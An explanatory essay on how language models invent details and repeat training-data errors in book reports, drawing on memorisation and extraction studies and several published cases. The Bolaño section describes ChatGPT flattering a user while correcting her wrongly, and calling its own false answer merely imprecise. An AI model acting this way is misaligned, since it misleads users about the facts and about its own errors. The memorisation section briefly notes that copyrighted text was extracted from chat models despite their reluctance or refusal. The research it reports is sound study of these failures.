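# Why language models write generic and unfaithful reports on books they have not read, and how errors in training data become confident falsehoods

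## What a language model has in place of a book

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. Most people use one through a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. When asked about a book it has no copy of, a model will usually produce a report anyway, in good prose and at the requested length. The report tends to mix remarks that would fit hundreds of other books with details that are not in the book. The model may also repeat factual mistakes from its training text without any sign of doubt.

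A detail that a model invents and a mistake that it repeats from its training data can look identical, but they arise in different ways. Both depend on what the model retains after training, which is rather unlike a collection of stored books.

### Predicting the next token

Models handle text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. During training, the model takes in a stretch of text from its corpus (a huge collection of web pages, books and articles) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, then adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, so that this token would get a slightly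 higher probability another time. Training drives down the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the text that occurred. A confident wrong prediction therefore raises this average much more than a hesitant one.

The same calculation produces new text. The model computes the probabilities, and the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "It was the best of times, it was the worst of", almost all the probability falls on "times". In a report on an obscure novel, the probability after "The heroine's younger sister is called" is spread thinly over many names, but the software still picks one.

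The first stage of training does not mark sentences as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, explains that the model sees only examples of fluent language, none of them labeled "invalid". Training therefore treats a review that gets a plot wrong the same way as one that gets it right.

### From base model to assistant

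A model that has gone through only this stage is called a base model. It continues documents, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. If someone asks GPT-3, a base model, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well continue with similar requests about climate change and then the big bang. This is a sensible guess about the rest of the page, since such a request could easily appear in a list of exercises.

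Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes an early version of the method. People wrote example answers to customers' requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on them. People also ranked several of the model's outputs, and a second model learned from the rankings to predict which answer a person would prefer. Further training then pushed GPT-3 towards answers that the second model scored highly. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a similar practice at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The model receives a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and completes the Assistant's turn. Training then makes helpful and accurate replies more likely, and inaccurate or harmful ones less likely. Marks, Lindsey and Olah think the assistant is still completing a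 document, though they are unsure how complete this account is.

This second stage probably teaches a model much more about how a book report should look than about any particular book. In 2022 OpenAI said its post-training used less than 2 per cent of the computation and data of the first stage, and concluded that it had limited ability to teach the model anything new. That figure is now out of date. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the post by Marks and colleagues, notes that post-training grew substantially during 2025. Even so, the first stage is where a model is trained on large numbers of novels and reviews of novels.

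### Weights and context

An assistant can draw on its parametric memory, which is whatever training has left in the weights, or on its context, which is the text available to it while it answers, including the request, the conversation so far and any document the user has supplied. If a user pastes the last chapter of an unpublished novel into a chatbot and asks who dies, the answer has to come from the context. It has to come from the weights if the user asks who dies at the end of *Hamlet* without pasting any text and the chatbot doesn't search the web.

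In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested this contrast with 25 famous books. One prompt gave the title and author and asked for a very detailed plot summary. The other supplied the full text without the title or author and told the model not to use any earlier knowledge of the book. This doesn't fully separate the two conditions, because a model given the text of *Hamlet* still has what it learned about the play in training, and an instruction cannot remove that from its weights.

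Most novels used to be too long for a language model to take in at once. The first generation of these models could hold a few thousand tokens of context, while *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the longest book in the experiment, runs to about half a million words, or close to 600,000 tokens. The two models that Fu and colleagues used, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, can each hold a million tokens. A current chatbot can often take in a whole novel, but only if somebody supplies the text.

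### Four situations

A request for a book report can find the model in any of four situations.

- The text is in its context, because the user uploaded it or because the software fetched it.
- The text is absent, but the model remembers much of it from training. "Remembers" here means only that the weights allow the model to reproduce the text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, give an extreme case: from the first few words of the opening chapter, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.
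- The model has only what other people wrote about the book, in reviews, encyclopedia articles and study guides.
- The model has the title and the author's name, and whatever those suggest about period and genre.

These overlap. For a classic, the weights will hold both pieces of the text and a good deal of commentary, and a correct plot summary could come from either. Even an exact quotation may come from a source other than the book. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training did not include whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could continue the text in four small places where the book quotes famous words, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. Phi 4 had very likely picked these up elsewhere on the web. A user who tried the model on one of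 those passages might wrongly conclude that its weights held the book.

Fluent prose is little help in judging whether a model knows a book, because the fluency comes from the whole training corpus, not from that book. A model that has processed many book reports can produce the form of one (setting, conflict, themes, a comment on the style) for any title. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to summarise 150 novels under four different prompts, which produced 5,400 summaries. Two of the prompts contained the full text and two contained only the title and author, but all four asked the model to "summarize the above story".

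On average, the summaries written without the text were shorter and named fewer people and places. This difference is of little use to a reader with a single summary, because average length also ranged from about 440 to 860 tokens across the four prompts and from 225 to 1,257 across the nine models. A short summary may just reflect the model or the prompt. The novels were also old and out of copyright, so most of them were probably in the models' training data. The results therefore apply mainly to books that a model can partly recall, and much less to books for which it has only a title.

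### A book can be in the corpus and leave almost nothing behind

It would be convenient if a list of the training data settled which situation applied. It doesn't, as Cooper and colleagues found when they measured how much of particular books a model can reproduce word for word. They gave the model 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Then they moved ten characters along and repeated the calculation, to the end of the book. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

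*P*(continuation) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Even a model that gave each correct token a probability of 90 per cent would reproduce a 50-token passage only about once in 200 attempts, since 0.9⁵⁰ is roughly 0.5 per cent. A high probability of reproducing the whole passage therefore almost always means that the model has memorised it.

*Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* are both in Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B. Passages that the model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1 per cent covered 90.89 per cent of *Harry Potter* but only 0.38 per cent of *Sandman Slim*. *Sandman Slim* is more typical. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books, and for this model the share covered was below 2 per cent in most of them, even when the threshold was lowered to 0.1 per cent. Popularity, and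 the copying of text across the web that comes with it, seems to explain part of the difference.

These figures measure only exact wording, though. A model that cannot reproduce a page of *Sandman Slim* may still store a rough version of its plot, learned from the novel or its reviews. But the figures do show that a book's presence in the training data does not mean the model can consult it.

### Marking a book report

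Take an invented novel, *The Holm Ferry*. Karin, a young woman on a Danish island, inherits her father's ferry in 1919, and in the last chapter her brother Jens emigrates to Canada. One careless review on the web has Jens drowning. A model that has met the review and never the novel might write a report like this:

| Sentence in the report | How it stands to the book | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Karin takes over the island ferry after her father's death. | The opening chapters support it. | Faithful |
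| The novel explores the weight of the past and the strength of family ties. | It would fit a large share of family novels. | Generic statement |
| In the harbour office Karin finds a letter that names her real mother. | The book has no such letter, and neither has any other source. | Fabrication |
| Jens drowns in the final chapter. | The book contradicts it; the review contains it. | Copied error |

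A statement is faithful if the source that it claims to report supports it. The generic sentence about family ties may well be faithful to *The Holm Ferry*, but someone could write it without knowing anything about the book. A fabrication is specific and false, and the model made it up. A copied error is also false, but it comes from the training data or from a page that the model retrieved while answering. Readers can't tell from the wording that the letter is a fabrication and the drowning is a copied error; they have to look for the review. Correcting the review before training might have kept the model from reporting that Jens drowned, but the letter had no source to correct.

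Such falsehoods are usually called "hallucinations", which OpenAI defines as plausible but false statements that language models generate. That definition covers both the letter and the drowning without distinguishing them. Kalai and colleagues mention another common definition, output not grounded in the training data or the prompt, which excludes the drowning because a review in the training data supports it. They describe repeated mistakes with the old programmers' phrase "garbage in, garbage out". They also report a distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. If the prompt contained the whole of *The Holm Ferry*, Jens's drowning would be intrinsic. The model could also have replied that it had not seen the novel, which is called an abstention.

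A report can be faithful to a book but false about the world, or the reverse. Suppose the narrator of *The Holm Ferry* misremembers and puts the sinking of the *Titanic* in 1913. A faithful report would say that the narrator gives the year as 1913, although that date is false. A model without the text would very probably say that the narrator gives 1912, which is the correct year but misreports the book, because nearly every page in its corpus that dates the sinking gives 1912.

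### What "calibrated" means

The remaining term concerns confidence. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when she announces a 70 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure she uses. Kalai and colleagues take this standard from a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid. A forecaster can be calibrated without being skilled. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

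A language model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent should be correct. Base models often come close to this. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities matched its results well, but the match grew worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training.

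A calibrated model can still fill a book report with falsehoods. Suppose it gives each of five names for Karin's mother a probability of 20 per cent, and one of them is right. The software picks one name and is wrong four times out of five. The report shows the name without its probability, so the sentence reads just like one containing a name with a probability of 99 per cent.

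## Four documented cases: a novel, a reading list, quotations and a research paper

Sentences like those about *The Holm Ferry* have appeared in real answers about a Chilean author's novel, in a newspaper's summer reading list, in a book about truth and in the summary of a paper on poetry. In each case, somebody checked the statements against the source and published the result. These statements are harder to sort than those about the invented novel, because outsiders can't search all the training data of ChatGPT or Claude. A false detail therefore counts as a fabrication here if nobody has found it elsewhere.

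### *The Savage Detectives*

Roberto Bolaño's *The Savage Detectives* (1998) follows two young poets, Arturo Belano and Ulises Lima, searching for Cesárea Tinajero, a nearly forgotten poet of the 1920s. More than forty narrators give testimony in the long middle part, and readers can easily lose track of them. A university teacher who teaches the novel describes two conversations with ChatGPT about it in the blog post *The Savage Detectives VI* and an earlier post on the same blog.

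The teacher's wife, Fiona, had the earlier conversation when she was partway through the book and wanted help with a minor character, Heimito Künst. The teacher quotes most of her questions but few of the replies, so readers have to infer most of ChatGPT's statements from her objections. ChatGPT apparently described Künst as an artist or poet who had been in prison in Latin America. Fiona thought the prison was in Europe. Both locations seem to be wrong, since in the novel Künst is in jail with Lima in Israel.

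Fiona next suggested, correctly, that the man Lima brings to a friend's apartment in Israel could be Künst. The novel gives the man's name as Heimito, which is Künst's first name. ChatGPT kept trying to correct her, in one reply calling her thought "excellent and very understandable" and saying that many careful readers had wondered the same thing. She also had to point out that Künst narrates part of the story himself, in chapter 12. The conversation ran to 10,229 words, fewer than 300 of them hers. At the end she asked whether ChatGPT had a copy of the book, and it answered that it had no access to the full text.

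The teacher later put ten questions to the free version of ChatGPT. It answered the broad ones well, listing literary ambition, friendship and exile, and the mythology of the avant-garde as themes, and the teacher thought some of its remarks would have been among the more valuable ones in class. But its plot summary left out Amadeo Salvatierra, the old man whose information about Tinajero sends Belano and Lima to find her. When the teacher asked about him, ChatGPT wrote that the two poets visit him early in the novel with García Madero, the young narrator of the first part. García Madero doesn't go with them, and the account of the visit runs through the second part as far as page 588.

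The answers got worse when the teacher asked what finally happens to the two poets. ChatGPT said Belano was "possibly present during a conflict" in Africa and, after another question, that the novel is unclear about whether he was in Liberia or Angola. The novel clearly puts him in both countries, and other characters last see him in the middle of the Liberian civil war. ChatGPT also said that Lima disappears in Europe, but he last appears in Mexico City. When the teacher objected, ChatGPT replied that the last sightings were "more precise (and more interesting)" than its previous answer had suggested. As the teacher points out, the first answer was wrong rather than imprecise, because Mexico is not in Europe.

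The statements about literary ambition and friendship are generic, since they would fit many novels about young writers. So is a line the teacher liked, that the book would be a story if it were shorter and an archive if it were longer. García Madero's presence at the visit and Lima's end in Europe look like fabrications. The first answer about Belano in Africa was more vague than false.

Nobody has identified a copied error in either conversation. The teacher believes that ChatGPT was drawing on published criticism and sites such as Wikipedia, which would fit with its being better at interpretation than at plot, but doesn't trace any mistake to a particular page. ChatGPT told Fiona that Bolaño's fragmentary structure makes it easy to blur separate testimonies together. That may be true, but the model produced this explanation in the same way as the mistakes, so it isn't much evidence of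 their cause.

### The summer reading list

On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* carried a "Summer reading list for 2025" in a special section that *The Philadelphia Inquirer* had distributed a few days earlier. According to an NPR report carried by Connecticut Public (2025), only five of the 15 titles were real. These were the last five entries, starting with Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse* at number 11 (Axios, *Chicago paper's "reading list" full of fake, likely AI-generated titles*, 2025).

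Both newspapers got the section from King Features, a company that supplies ready-made material to newspapers. Marco Buscaglia, the freelancer who compiled the list, told *The Washington Post*, in an interview reprinted in IBJ's *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up*, that he had considered looking at Goodreads or calling local bookstores but asked a chatbot instead. He wasn't sure whether it was ChatGPT or Claude. He didn't check the titles, and neither did the *Sun-Times*, which said in a statement quoted by Popverse that it had published the section "without review from our editorial team".

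The invented books were plausible for their supposed authors. The list credited Isabel Allende with *Tidewater Dreams*, billed as her first climate fiction novel, and Percival Everett with *The Rainmakers*, set in a near-future American West where artificial rain is a luxury. Smart Bitches, Trashy Books' *Philadephia Inquirer and Chicago Sun-Times Publish Summer Reading List of Nonexistent Books* includes two more of the descriptions. Andy Weir supposedly followed his real novel *The Martian* with *The Last Algorithm*, in which a programmer discovers that a conscious AI has been secretly influencing world events. Taylor Jenkins Reid's supposed book, *The Collector's Piece*, was about a reclusive art collector and a journalist, with "the same compelling character development" as her real novel *Daisy Jones & The Six*.

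The praise for Reid's characters is generic, because it would suit the next book by almost any successful novelist. The plots are invented, probably from what each author is known for and from common storylines. The true details, such as Weir's earlier books, make the invented plots easier to believe.

Two of the ten nonexistent books, however, share their titles with real novels. Schmidt points out in *The Curious Case of the AI-Generated Summer Reading Roundup* that *Migrations*, which the list credited to Maggie O'Farrell, is by Charlotte McConaghy. Book and Film Globe's *These Aren’t the Books You’re Looking For* mentions that *Hurricane Season*, which the list also credited to the wrong author, is a novel by Fernanda Melchor. The model may have credited real novels to the wrong people, or it may have produced ordinary phrases that novelists had already used. There is no sign that it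 copied the wrong credits from a web page.

Readers noticed the mistake because they recognised the authors but not the books, and they wrote about it on social media, according to *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* (2025). PEN America reports that Min Jin Lee, whom the list credited with a novel called *Nightshade Market*, posted that she had not written it and would not be writing it. Anyone could have caught this error by checking a library catalogue, but a freelancer, a syndicate and two newspapers missed it.

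### Quotations in *The Future of Truth*

A quotation is harder to check, because someone has to find the passage or ask the speaker. Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth: How AI Reshapes Reality* in May 2026. Five days later, a reporter from *The New York Times* asked him for the source of a remark attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the research agency of the US military. The newspaper soon ran a front-page story after identifying more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations, according to Futurism's *Book About AI's Effects on the "Future of Truth"*.

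Rosenbaum's book attributed two of the quotations to *How Emotions Are Made* by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. NDTV reprints one that begins "Emotions aren't just reactions to truth — they're how we construct truth". Barrett said that the quotations were not in her book and were also wrong. She does not think emotions are reactions, and she tends to avoid the word "truth". The technology journalist Kara Swisher also denied saying that an advanced language model is like a mirror that reflects our own morality back at us.

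The content of these sentences is close to generic. Many people have compared AI to a mirror, and the rest of the Barrett quotation, about young people making meaning out of emotional and social signals, would fit many popular psychology books. The fabrication lies in presenting the words as a direct quotation from a named person. Barrett does use the word "construct", because she argues that the brain constructs emotions, so the invented sentence uses some of her vocabulary to make a claim she rejects.

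Nobody has traced any of the false quotations to an earlier web page, although a misattributed quotation might well have come from one. The printed book is now a source itself. If a future model learns the sentence from it and credits Barrett, the model will be copying the book's error.

Rosenbaum at first admitted to a "handful" of bad quotations. In October, he put the number at 26 in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026). *Steven Rosenbaum* (Harbinger, 2026), the page for a podcast interview with him the following month, gives about 20 AI-fabricated quotations. The lower figure may leave out real remarks that were misworded or attributed to the wrong speaker.

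Rosenbaum says in his defence that he wrote the book himself and disclosed his use of AI in the acknowledgements. He says he used it to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. The manuscript went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He says the false material was easy to catch early on, because links didn't work or a quotation had no source, but the errors that survived read cleanly. He accepts that he should have caught them. According to Harbinger, he paid for a page-by-page correction and republished the book.

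This account plausibly explains how the errors got past the editors. Editors largely check whether a sentence is clear and supports the argument, and a fluent invented quotation easily passes that test. But the account doesn't explain why nobody opened Barrett's book. Rosenbaum also wonders whether companies include hallucinations as part of their business model. He follows this with a sentence he got by asking ChatGPT for OpenAI's position on truth, but a chatbot's answer is not a statement by OpenAI.

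Rosenbaum writes in his essay that the AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, some of the 26 may have been genuine quotations in the model's context that it altered while polishing the prose, which is a different failure from quoting a book without having its text. The Barrett quotations could have arisen either way, since a model might also have turned somebody's paraphrase of her ideas into a direct quotation.

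### The 27 per cent memory gain

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) writes that he asked Claude in April to summarise one of his own research papers. As its author, he could check the result himself. The summary included a false claim that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27 per cent, and it dated the paper to 2019.

Sam Illingworth and Kirsten Jack published the paper in 2018, in the journal *Climate Risk Management*. They ran poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester for people living with mental health needs and one in Bristol for refugees and people seeking asylum. They analysed the poems written there about environmental change to learn what the participants knew and thought about it. The study was qualitative, did not look at memory, and does not contain the 27 per cent figure.

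As far as anyone knows, the model made up the memory gain, though it may have taken the number from another study and attached it to the wrong paper. It may also have made up the date, or copied it from a database that wrongly lists the paper under 2019. Illingworth doesn't quote enough of the summary to show whether the rest was generic, but he says it had the confident tone of an abstract. He also says that a figure such as 27 per cent makes a sentence feel checked. A vaguer claim, such as "Poetry may help people remember", would have been just as wrong about this paper but less convincing.

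The finding is odd even as a guess, because the paper's title, *Rhyme and reason: using poetry to talk to underserved audiences about environmental change*, suggests workshops or public outreach rather than a memory experiment. Without the exact request, it is hard to tell what information Claude had.

Illingworth adds that, in his own use, the tools have improved since then and have almost stopped inventing references. He now mostly sees overclaiming, such as a summary of a real source that presents a correlation as a cause.

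### Missing settings and missing successes

The published accounts leave out much that an experimenter would have written down.

| Case | Model | Exact request | Was the source in the context? | Was web search on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Savage Detectives* | ChatGPT, version not given | Published | Apparently not | Not stated |
| Reading list | ChatGPT or Claude | Not published | Impossible for the ten invented books | Not stated |
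| *The Future of Truth* | ChatGPT and Claude, versions not given | Not published | Not stated | Not stated |
| Illingworth's paper | Claude, "the top model of the time" | Not published | Not stated | Not stated |

The last two columns matter most. If Illingworth uploaded his paper, Claude contradicted a text it had been given, and the case has little to do with unread sources. If he gave only a title, the model had to fill in everything else. If it used search, it may also have copied errors from the pages it retrieved. For the reading list, even the kind of software is uncertain. The *Sun-Times* wrote of an "AI agent", a term that often means a program that can search and carry out several steps on its own, while Buscaglia spoke of chatbots.

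We also can't tell from these cases how often such failures happen. People published them because something had gone wrong, so they leave out accurate responses as well as failures that nobody noticed. Illingworth says that he couldn't have spotted the false finding from the summary alone if the paper had been someone else's.

The counts within the cases are not failure rates either. Ten invented books out of 15 describes a single list, and Buscaglia may have dropped or added titles before he sent it. To turn Rosenbaum's 26 into a rate, we would need the total number of quotations the models handled. His figure of more than 400 citations can't be used as that total, since a citation can support a fact as well as a quotation. Measuring a failure rate requires choosing the books before seeing the answers, then counting both the correct answers and the wrong ones.

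## Which books models remember: tests on novels

*Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) tested how often two OpenAI models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, could supply a character's name that had been removed from a short passage. The passages came from 571 works of fiction chosen in advance. This task is much narrower than writing a book report.

### The missing-name test

The works date from 1749 to 2020 and include classics, bestsellers, Pulitzer nominees, genre fiction, novels by Black authors and Global Anglophone fiction (here, English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain). A program searched each book for passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one person's name and no other names. The researchers drew 100 of these passages at random from each book and masked the name. They asked the model for the missing word and told it to guess if it was unsure. A book's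 score is the percentage of the 100 names that the model got right.

In one test passage from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, the narrator curses someone, whose name is blanked out, for not giving her a short biography of the man she is about to interview. The name is Kate, but nothing in the passage suggests it. One of the researchers took the whole test using only the passages and scored 0 per cent. Always answering "Mary", the most frequent name in the set, would score 0.6 per cent.

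The researchers also ran the test on BERT, an older and much smaller model. It scored close to zero on nearly every book but got 13 per cent on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. BERT's training data included a collection supposedly of free books by unpublished authors. Chang and colleagues found *Fifty Shades of Grey* and several other published novels in a copy of that collection, so in this case the test had correctly identified a book from the training data.

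GPT-4 scored 98 per cent on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76 per cent on the first *Harry Potter* book and 57 per cent on *1984*. Average scores for whole groups of books were far lower.

| Group | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Novels from before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Pulitzer nominees | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Global Anglophone fiction | 2.0% | 0.9% |
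| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% | 1.1% |

Both models are long out of date, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but they show how uneven a model's memory of fiction can be. A reader who had tried GPT-4 only on *Alice* would have greatly overestimated how well it knew a typical prize-winning novel.

The score for *Alice* probably also exaggerates how exactly GPT-4 remembered the text. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) points out that names such as Alice appear too often in the 2023 passages, which makes the test easier. If one character is in almost every scene, a model only has to recognise the book and answer with that character's name. The 0.6 per cent baseline doesn't allow for this, because it comes from guessing the same name for all 571 books.

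Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar test on 20 well-known books, with a more even spread of names. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, correctly filled in the missing name in 38.6 per cent of the English passages. The passages differ from those in the 2023 test, so GPT-4o's lower score doesn't mean that it remembered less than GPT-4. When the researchers left the names in and asked for the title and author, GPT-4o was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Recognising a famous book was evidently much easier than recalling who was in a particular scene. Scores on the name test were close to zero for books published in 2024, which were probably not in the models' training data.

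### Popularity and copies

Chang and colleagues suspected that the models knew some books better because the web contains more copies of them. They took ten short strings of words from each book and counted exact matches in Google, Bing and two large text collections, C4 and the Pile. They then ranked the books by number of matches and by GPT-4's score, and compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

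For books from before 1928, the correlation was between 0.70 and 0.84, depending on where the researchers searched. For later books, most of them in copyright, it was between 0.21 and 0.41, perhaps partly because fewer copies of them are online.

Many of the matches for copyrighted books were only excerpts from reviews and quotation pages on Goodreads, study guides on LitCharts, and flashcards on Quizlet. A novel that teachers assign can reach a training corpus in hundreds of pieces, even if nobody has posted the whole text. Chang and colleagues do not claim that the web copies caused GPT-4's memory of the books, since a popular book also has more library copies and more quotations in journals, and may appear several times in a training corpus.

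Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained their own models, so they could separate the effect of a book's popularity from the effect of how often its text appeared in the training data. They took passages from popular and little-read books on Project Gutenberg, an archive of mostly out-of-copyright texts, removed matching documents from the training corpus, and then inserted the passages a set number of times, up to 256. When the number of copies was the same, models with one billion weights remembered passages from popular and unpopular books about equally well, and models with eight billion did only slightly better on the popular books. The corpus still contained what other people had written about the books, but this added little to the models' memory of the wording.

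How well the models remembered a passage depended on the number of copies relative to the size of the corpus. The same number of copies generally left a weaker memory in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. These models are small by commercial standards, and the researchers inserted short passages rather than whole novels. Still, the experiment makes it likely that models recite famous books better mainly because the training data contains more copies of them.

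Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, measured a book's popularity by its number of Goodreads ratings. Across 32 books, this number had a correlation of 0.5 with how closely a version of Llama 3.1 70B reproduced the text. In a smaller test of nine books, however, *The First Book of Adam and Eve* was among the better remembered, although it had only 344 ratings. The number of Goodreads ratings is a poor guide to how often an old religious text appears on the web.

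### Wrong names from familiar books

The wrong answers in the 2023 test help to explain where some false details come from. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of the books that GPT-4 knew best and the tenth that it knew least. From each group they collected the names most closely associated with those books, and made two lists of equal length with no names in common. They then looked at the wrong answers for all the other books and counted how many came from each list. Their measure was

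*o* = log [*P*(name from a well-known book | error) / *P*(name from a little-known book | error)]

A value of zero would mean that wrong answers came equally often from both lists. The result was 1.34 for ChatGPT and 1.37 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave names from the well-known books nearly four times as often as names from the other list. When the researchers randomly shuffled the names between the lists, they almost never got a difference this large (*p* < 0.0001).

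Chang and colleagues conclude that information from memorised books "bleeds out into other narrative contexts". If the same thing happens in a longer answer, a report on *The Holm Ferry* might give Karin a sister with a false name taken from a much more famous family novel.

This evidence is limited because the test covered only names and the models had to guess. Some of the effect may also come from how common the names are. Emma and Tom are characters in novels that GPT-4 knew well, but they are also common English names, which a model would be likely to guess even without knowing the book. Shuffling the lists doesn't rule this out.

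The wrong titles that Srivastava and colleagues collected show a similar pattern. When models failed to identify a passage, they named another popular book in 61 per cent of cases and gave no answer in 39 per cent. A common mistake was to name J.K. Rowling correctly but choose the wrong *Harry Potter* book. Here too, the models may have been drawing on something specific from the familiar book, or just producing a title that is very common in their training data.

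### Whole novels and small fragments

More recent studies have measured how much of a book's text a model can reproduce, and the results vary widely, even within one model. Using 50-token prompts, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised essentially all of *1984*, and it seems to have memorised all of *The Great Gatsby* and *Ulysses* too. With the same method, they could recover only about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and almost nothing of Graham Greene's *The Third Man*.

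*Beloved* is well known, so fame alone doesn't explain the difference. How a company trains its model also matters. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, but two models of similar size from other companies, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, could reproduce only about 4 and 6 per cent.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found similar extremes in commercial chatbots. In tests in August and September 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94 per cent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby*, *Frankenstein* and the first *Harry Potter*, nearly word for word. *Beloved* and *Catch-22* were also among the 13 older books in the study, but Claude did not come close to reproducing either in full. Across the four chatbots, most attempts recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. The researchers extracted none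 of *The Duchess War*, a romance by Courtney Milan, from any of the chatbots.

Even these results probably overstate how well the chatbots remember most novels, because Ahmed and colleagues chose mainly books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised. A novel picked at random from a library would probably give a result closer to that for *The Third Man* than to that for *1984*.

### When a model cannot recite a book

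A model that can't recite a novel may still have been trained on it. Llama 3.1 70B, the older Llama 1 65B and the smaller Pythia 12B all had Books3, which includes the first *Harry Potter*, in their training data. Using the same measure for all three, Cooper and colleagues found 91 per cent of the book for Llama 3.1 70B, 25 per cent for Llama 1 65B and 0.4 per cent for Pythia 12B.

Longer prompts can also recover more of a book. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 800 tokens of *Beloved* at a time instead of 50, the share of the novel they could recover rose from about 12.5 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. The model was the same in both tests, so the short prompts had missed most of what it remembered.

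Seeing a text may also affect a model too weakly for the model to recite it. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages four times, the larger model gave some of them a measurably higher probability than it would have without seeing them, but could not reproduce them. Differences in exact recitation began to appear only at 16 copies. In another experiment, they inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, and by the end the model no longer remembered them.

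Post-training can also hide what a model has memorised. Ma and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 70B could continue passages from *Alice* perfectly, while the chat version reproduced almost nothing from any of nine books. The researchers later recovered *Alice* from the chat model almost as completely as from the base model, so its weights still held the text. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-4.1 produced only 4 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* because it refused to continue after the first chapter, which makes that figure a poor measure of how much of the rest it remembered.

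When a model does badly on an obscure book, there may be no way to tell why. Llama did badly on *Rosin the Beau*, which had two ratings on Goodreads, and on *Science and Medieval Thought*, which had none. Ma and colleagues say they can't tell whether these books were missing from the training data or were included but the model retained little of them.

*Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) compares three models' versions of 12 titles with the originals. All three models reproduced the plot of "The Tortoise and the Hare" completely, but their versions of five Urdu classics had almost no plot in common with the originals. The paper treats this as confirmation that the Urdu classics are absent from the training data, but the models might have failed to reproduce the plots even if the books were in it. Five titles are also very few for a conclusion about a whole literature.

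### Reciting a book and knowing what happens in it

A model can know something about a book without being able to recite it. Srivastava and colleagues had their passages machine-translated into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, in which they could find no published translation of the books. The models could hardly have memorised this wording, but GPT-4o still gave the right title and author for 69.4 per cent of the passages. Masking the characters' names reduced accuracy on these translations from 36.5 per cent to 6.7 per cent, on average across the models tested.

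Paraphrases can teach models facts better than exact copies. Wei and colleagues trained some models on repeated copies of invented biographies and others on reworded versions. They then gave the models only a person's name and asked for details such as the person's university. When the biographies had appeared many times, the larger model did better if it had been trained on the reworded versions. Reviews and study guides, which retell the same events in different words, may likewise help models learn the plot of a novel.

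That knowledge often comes mixed with invention. Ahmed and colleagues recovered no text of *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1 that was close enough to count as memorised. But the model wrote a scene in which Ser Waymar, a young knight, fights pale creatures called the Others and falls, as he does in the novel's prologue. It also had him whisper "For the Watch". In the novel he shouts "For Robert!", and "For the Watch" is what Jon Snow's attackers say four books later. Ahmed and colleagues noticed many outputs that kept names and plot elements like this, but they did not measure their accuracy.

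The reverse can also happen. A model can recite a novel just by predicting each token from the ones before it, but to summarise the novel it has to select a few important events from hundreds of pages and describe them in new words.

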